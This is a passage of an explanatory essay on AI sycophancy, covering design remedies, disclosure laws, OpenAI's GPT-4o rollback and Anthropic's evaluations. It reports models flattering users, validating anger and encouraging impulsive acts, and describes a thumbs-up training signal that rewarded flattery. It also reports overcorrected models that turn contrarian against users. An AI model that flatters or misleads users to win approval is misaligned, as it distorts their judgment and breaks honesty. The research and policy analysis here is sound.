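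A model can consider the other side without asking the user anything. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) had six models consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. This reduced sycophancy to almost nothing, and the models still responded to real evidence. Instructing them not to be sycophantic helped less and sometimes backfired. The study measured the models' answers, not whether users' judgment improved.

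Neither method can supply facts the employee never knew. A question about the other side can also sound like an accusation, especially to someone who has just described being hurt.

### Stating what would change the assessment

An assistant can give the user something to check by naming the evidence that would change its assessment. The model in the Trump experiment did something similar when it asked people what would count against their suspicion. It also used other techniques, so it isn't clear how much this one contributed to the fall in belief.

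Telling users what would change an assessment also shows them how to get the answer they want. Anthropic found that some people respond to an unwelcome assessment with a lot of one-sided detail. An employee who learns that a cancelled lunch would count against their colleagues may remember a vague remark about lunch as a cancellation.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) addresses the opposite danger, that a model trained not to give in may also ignore good reasons to change its answer. If the employee adds that the four had booked a table for four a week earlier, the assistant should become more suspicious of them. Naming the relevant evidence in advance makes it easier to tell whether the assistant later changed its answer because of new evidence or pressure.

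### Separating sympathy from endorsement

Like a sympathetic friend, an assistant can respond separately to an employee's feeling and accusation. This supports shared reality because the employee gets emotional support without false confirmation of a belief.

The experiments on tone and tact described earlier suggest that a kind objection can work as well as a cold one. People also want kindness. In one of the studies by Ibrahim and colleagues, 391 people discussed a personal situation with a flattering or a neutral AI. They rated the flattering version much higher for emotional support (by 0.54 standard deviations) and for recognising their strengths (0.73), but not detectably higher for practical advice or new perspectives.

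That study doesn't show whether sympathy alone would have satisfied them, because the researchers used a second step to remove any remaining validating language from the neutral version's replies. It would be useful for such experiments to include a version that is warm about people's feelings and neutral about their conduct.

Warmth may also be hard to add without side effects. An earlier paper by Ibrahim and colleagues in *Nature* found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Users can also mistake sympathy for agreement. The employee may remember "I'm sorry, being left out feels awful" as agreement that somebody left them out.

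### Reporting how opinion divides

An assistant could support norm calibration by estimating how many people would object to the message and saying who they tend to be. This is more useful than "that sounds reasonable", which doesn't show whether 55% or 95% of people would agree. It is also better than an average, which can hide the fact that an office is evenly split.

Models predict Americans' average judgments well, but nobody has shown that hearing a model's estimate improves people's own. A precise figure could also make an estimate look like a survey result. If the assistant has no data on the question, it is more honest to say "I'd guess most people would find this sarcastic, but I don't know your office" than "73%".

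An assistant could still flatter people by choosing which opinions to report. It might tell an employee who asks about a sarcastic message that many people value directness at work, which is true but has little to do with sarcasm. It can avoid this by reporting both the main objection and the main support, even when the user has asked about only one.

### Asking questions instead of giving advice

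Some designers would have the assistant give no advice. Hassan, Aboromi and Unkelos-Shpigel (2026), in *Trust by Design*, built an agent called CASELy that uses Socratic dialogue, asking questions to help people think. Students write about how they would respond to a realistic situation at university, and the agent then asks one question at a time based only on what they wrote. It refuses to advise or interpret, and finishes with a summary in the student's own words.

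The pilot trial had four participants, all software engineering students. Three used the agent and one went through the same steps without the dialogue, for about 15 minutes. They rated their experience of using the software on a questionnaire scored from −3 to +3. Those who had the dialogue averaged 1.50, and the student who didn't scored 0. With one person in the control group, that student's mood or standards could easily explain the difference. More importantly, the questionnaire measures what people think of the software, not whether they judge themselves or others more accurately.

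The interviews don't settle this either. One student said of the agent that whether or not you think correctly, "he tells you that you think correctly". Hassan and colleagues present this as evidence that the agent avoids inflating people's confidence, but it reads more like flattery. An agent that works only from the user's words and summarizes them back could well strengthen a mistaken account.

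The larger experiments described earlier give mixed evidence on whether asking people questions helps. Questions were associated with better unaided judgment afterwards in the study of news photographs, but made no detectable difference to the moderating effect that Conlon and Schwardmann found. Questions probably help most when people already know something relevant but haven't considered it, such as the invitations the employee turned down.

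### Suggesting someone to talk to

A suggestion to talk to a particular person is harder to ignore than a recommendation to "talk to someone you trust," and it lets the assistant choose someone whose view would be useful. A colleague who was at the lunch can supply facts, and a friend from another company can offer an independent opinion. Someone who already dislikes all four colleagues may not provide either.

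The facts could greatly change the employee's confidence. Suppose groups that forget someone are 20 times as likely to have waited for them by the lift as groups that leave someone out on purpose. Learning that the colleagues waited should then reduce the employee's confidence that the exclusion was deliberate from 95% to 49%. An assistant could not produce that evidence by reasoning, however carefully it reasoned.

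Such suggestions might also limit how much AI displaces human conversation. In the experiment where people felt they had talked enough after using a flattering AI, the effect was somewhat larger for those who would normally confide in a friend or relative than for those who would confide in a romantic partner. Sventek's *Has Being Human Fallen Out of Style?* quotes the philosopher Valerie Tiberius, who worries that agreeable bots may tempt people to spend less time with "disagreeable humans" than is good for them. An assistant that encourages people to talk to those humans would at least work against this, but none of the trials described here tested whether users follow such suggestions or benefit from them. The suggestions also don't help people who have nobody to ask, and they can do harm if the assistant picks the wrong person.

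### What trials have measured so far

The three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues is the closest thing to a long trial of these ideas. It included flattering, neutral and challenging versions of an AI. Users of the flattering version felt more certain of their perspectives than users of the challenging version, but not significantly more certain than users of the neutral one.

The neutral version didn't make people detectably humbler either, so the results are disappointing for designers. However, the researchers didn't know who was right in any of the situations people discussed, and lower certainty helps people who are overconfident but hurts those who are right. A proper test of the six measures would compare each one with an ordinary assistant, using the kind of privately recorded disputes proposed earlier.

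### Why an AI label may not suffice

Telling users that a chatbot is AI is easier than redesigning it, and lawmakers have turned to disclosure first. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, some participants saw the banner "This chatbot is AI, not human" above the chat throughout. Among the 2,610 people in the final analysis, the banner had no detectable effect on what they thought of the chatbot, how right they felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

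This isn't very surprising, since most people who open a chatbot know what it is. To discount its agreement, they would need to know how often it agrees with people who are wrong, and the label doesn't include that information.

The banners that warned about sycophancy gave some of that information, but they too failed to reduce the chatbot's influence. People who saw them felt just as understood and cared for, and the researchers suggest that flattery may work through this feeling, which a warning doesn't change. People may also accept that chatbots flatter users in general but doubt that a chatbot is flattering them.

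California's law on companion chatbots, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), requires less than the banner in the experiment. A company must tell users that a companion chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking it was human. For users it knows are minors, the company must disclose that the chatbot is AI and remind them at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. The company must also have a procedure for responding to suicidal users, and people injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

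An earlier version, described by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in July 2025, would have required a notice for every user at the start of each conversation and every three hours after that. The experiment suggests that adults lose little under the narrower law, because the notice probably wouldn't have changed their judgment. But its chats lasted only eight turns, so it provides little evidence about reminders to take a break after three hours. The law is also mainly about deception and suicide, so it would be unfair to judge it only by its effect on calibration.

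Companies can go further than the law. The blogger thezvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, quotes Anthropic's rule that Claude must never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know, even while playing a character. This protects people from a serious deception, but an AI can still flatter users who know it is a machine.

California has since moved from requiring disclosure towards regulating the chatbots themselves, at least for children. A second law, SB 1119, passed in September 2026 with OpenAI's support. It limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires companies to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). According to the bill's summary on CalMatters (2026), the law replaces the 2025 duties towards users known to be minors. From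 July 2027, it also requires companies to submit to independent audits and to assess risks to children before releasing a new chatbot.

The version of the bill that legislators considered in July also required measures to stop chatbots from being "excessively sycophantic" with children. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) analysis, it defined "sycophantic" as validating a user's preferences or desires with the main purpose or effect of increasing engagement. Because that definition depends on engagement rather than accuracy, it might not cover a chatbot that quickly tells a teenager they are right and ends the conversation. Legislators amended the bill again before it passed.

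### What OpenAI and Anthropic have done

The best-documented failure began on April 24, 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about a day.

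OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes ChatGPT's sycophancy to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose a candid reply scores one point higher than a flattering one on the existing signals, but two points lower on the thumbs-up data. Once the thumbs-up data carry more than a third of the total weight, training will favour the flattering reply, even if nobody intends it.

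OpenAI's automated evaluations of the model looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy. OpenAI decided to release the model based on the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when users like the model. It also said it had learned how much people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

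OpenAI already had a written rule against sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, had "an entire section" on the subject. Under the Model Spec, models should not say yes to everything and should push back politely when a request goes against the user's interests. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI also commits to serving users' interests rather than pursuing revenue or time on the site that doesn't benefit them.

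OpenAI now tests how well its models follow its Model Spec. The later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance, and OpenAI says the improvement over older models is partly genuine and partly due to changes in the document. The score covers the whole Model Spec, so a model could do well overall and still flatter people about their quarrels.

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic" and treats deliberately vague answers meant to placate people as a failure of honesty. This comes close to separating sympathy from endorsement.

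Anthropic gave the models it had trained on relationship scenarios a deliberately difficult test. The models had to continue real conversations in which older versions of Claude had been sycophantic, as if they had written the earlier replies themselves. On this test, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as its predecessor, and its rate of sycophancy was also lower in other areas. In one conversation, a user asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy. An older model changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 replied that the texts weren't clingy, but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

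These results are encouraging evidence about the models, but another copy of Claude did the grading, and Anthropic didn't measure whether users ended up with a more accurate view of themselves or their relationships. Anthropic has begun to track related qualities, such as honesty and respect for users' autonomy, in the system cards it publishes with new models, and it hopes to interview people after they have received guidance.

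### When users prefer the reply that misleads them

The GPT-4o update was an accident, but it came from a permanent pressure to please users. In user studies reported in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated an objective version of an AI 0.7 to 0.8 points lower on respect than more flattering versions, on a five-point scale, and about half a point lower on satisfaction. The versions they preferred included the ordinary one, which was already quite sycophantic.

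Developers who use satisfaction to decide which model to release will therefore tend to release the flattering one, and any developer that chooses the objective one may lose users to a competitor. The sycophancy warnings in the labelling experiment also made people slightly less inclined to return to the chatbot, so companies have little commercial reason to display them.

Conlon and Schwardmann reach a more hopeful conclusion. They find that market forces are not pushing companies towards greater sycophancy, and the participants in their experiment slightly preferred the less flattering chatbot. One possible reason is that their experiment was about practical decisions. People who ask about tax or investments want the right answer and may later find out if it was wrong.

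The employee may never find out, because if the message to the group chat goes badly, they can conclude that their colleagues were as hostile as they suspected and have no reason to go back and press thumbs-down. So competition is least likely to reward accuracy in conversations like this one, where flattery is most common.

Developers could ask people to rate a reply again weeks later, when they know more about how things turned out. A second rating would help with some questions, but not if everyone involved has kept quiet. Developers can also grade replies against a written standard instead of users' approval, as Anthropic does, or refuse to release models that fail a sycophancy test, as OpenAI has promised. These remedies all give less weight to what users say they like in the moment.

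### Paternalism

The employee asked for an opinion on a message, and may resent an assistant that turns the request into a lesson about overconfidence. Adults can choose friends who always take their side, so it isn't obvious why they shouldn't be able to choose an assistant that does the same.

An assistant that tells users what most people would think, and then helps with whatever they decide, leaves them freer than one that keeps that from them. Users who only want to complain can say so, and the assistant can then listen without giving a verdict, so that it neither lectures them nor pretends to agree.

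Consent can make stronger disagreement acceptable. Winecoff's *Artificial Sweeteners* (2025) describes a proposal for "antagonistic AI", which challenges people who have agreed to it, as a debating partner would. She warns that people may stop using a chatbot that constantly argues with them. However, letting users choose a style wouldn't solve the problem by itself, since most participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' last study chose the flattering version after trying all three. A reasonable compromise is to let users choose how gently an assistant speaks and how much it says unprompted, but not whether its assessment depends on the facts.

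### Whose norms the assistant should voice

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* noted that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, across every culture, and that no single default could suit them all. The point was about the assistant's personality, but it applies at least as much to social norms. A message that seems rude in one office may be ordinary banter in another.

An assistant can avoid some of this problem if it names the group whose opinion it is reporting and lets the user choose a more relevant one. It should also distinguish "many people would disapprove" from "this is wrong". An employee who reports harassment may face disapproval from most of the office. They need to know that to prepare for it, but the disapproval isn't a reason to think they are at fault.

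This doesn't make the assistant neutral, because in practice the developer decides when a norm deserves a mention and when the assistant should criticise it. Published documents such as the Model Spec at least let outsiders see and dispute those decisions.

### Contrarian replies

Developers who try to remove flattery may produce a contrarian assistant instead. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models favour the user in a dispute between two people. Most instructions only slightly reduced GPT-4.1's bias towards the user, which remained between 2.5 and 6.6 points on the paper's scale. Telling the model not to be sycophantic reversed the bias, to 5.9 points against the user. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, strongly favoured the user whatever the instructions.

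Like the contrarian reply about the lunch, this is no improvement, and developers who measure only how often their model agrees won't notice the problem.

Developers can improve calibration by testing models on pairs of conversations. A model's assessment should stay the same when the other party presents the same dispute, and it should change when an important fact changes. Flattering and contrarian assistants both fail the second part because they give nearly everyone the same verdict. The results from Bhalla and Gligorić suggest that models can do well on both kinds of change.

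### People in distress or in abusive relationships

The calibrating reply could be dangerous for some people. Someone whose partner controls their money and reads their messages may ask whether they are overreacting. An assistant that asks them to consider the partner's side may repeat what the partner tells them every day, and suggesting that they talk to the partner could put them at risk.

When a user describes a conflict with a partner, an assistant should look for signs of danger before it tries to balance the two sides. If it finds any, it should suggest talking to a specialist service, a doctor or a trusted friend rather than to the partner. It can do this without deciding whether the partner is abusive. It can say that nobody should have to be afraid at home and explain how to get confidential help, which is sensible advice even if the user's account is incomplete.

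People in acute distress may also be unable to use a challenge, even a fair one. Winecoff argues that developers should work with clinicians, social workers and patients to design any such system for people with mental health problems. None of the trials of flattering and challenging assistants described here was designed for people in either situation, so the average results are a poor guide to what would help them.

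But flattery isn't a safe default either, because abusive people also ask for advice and may describe themselves as the injured party. An assistant that believes every user will tell some abusers that their partner deserved it. If the assistant asks how the other person sees things, that may be the only objection those users hear.
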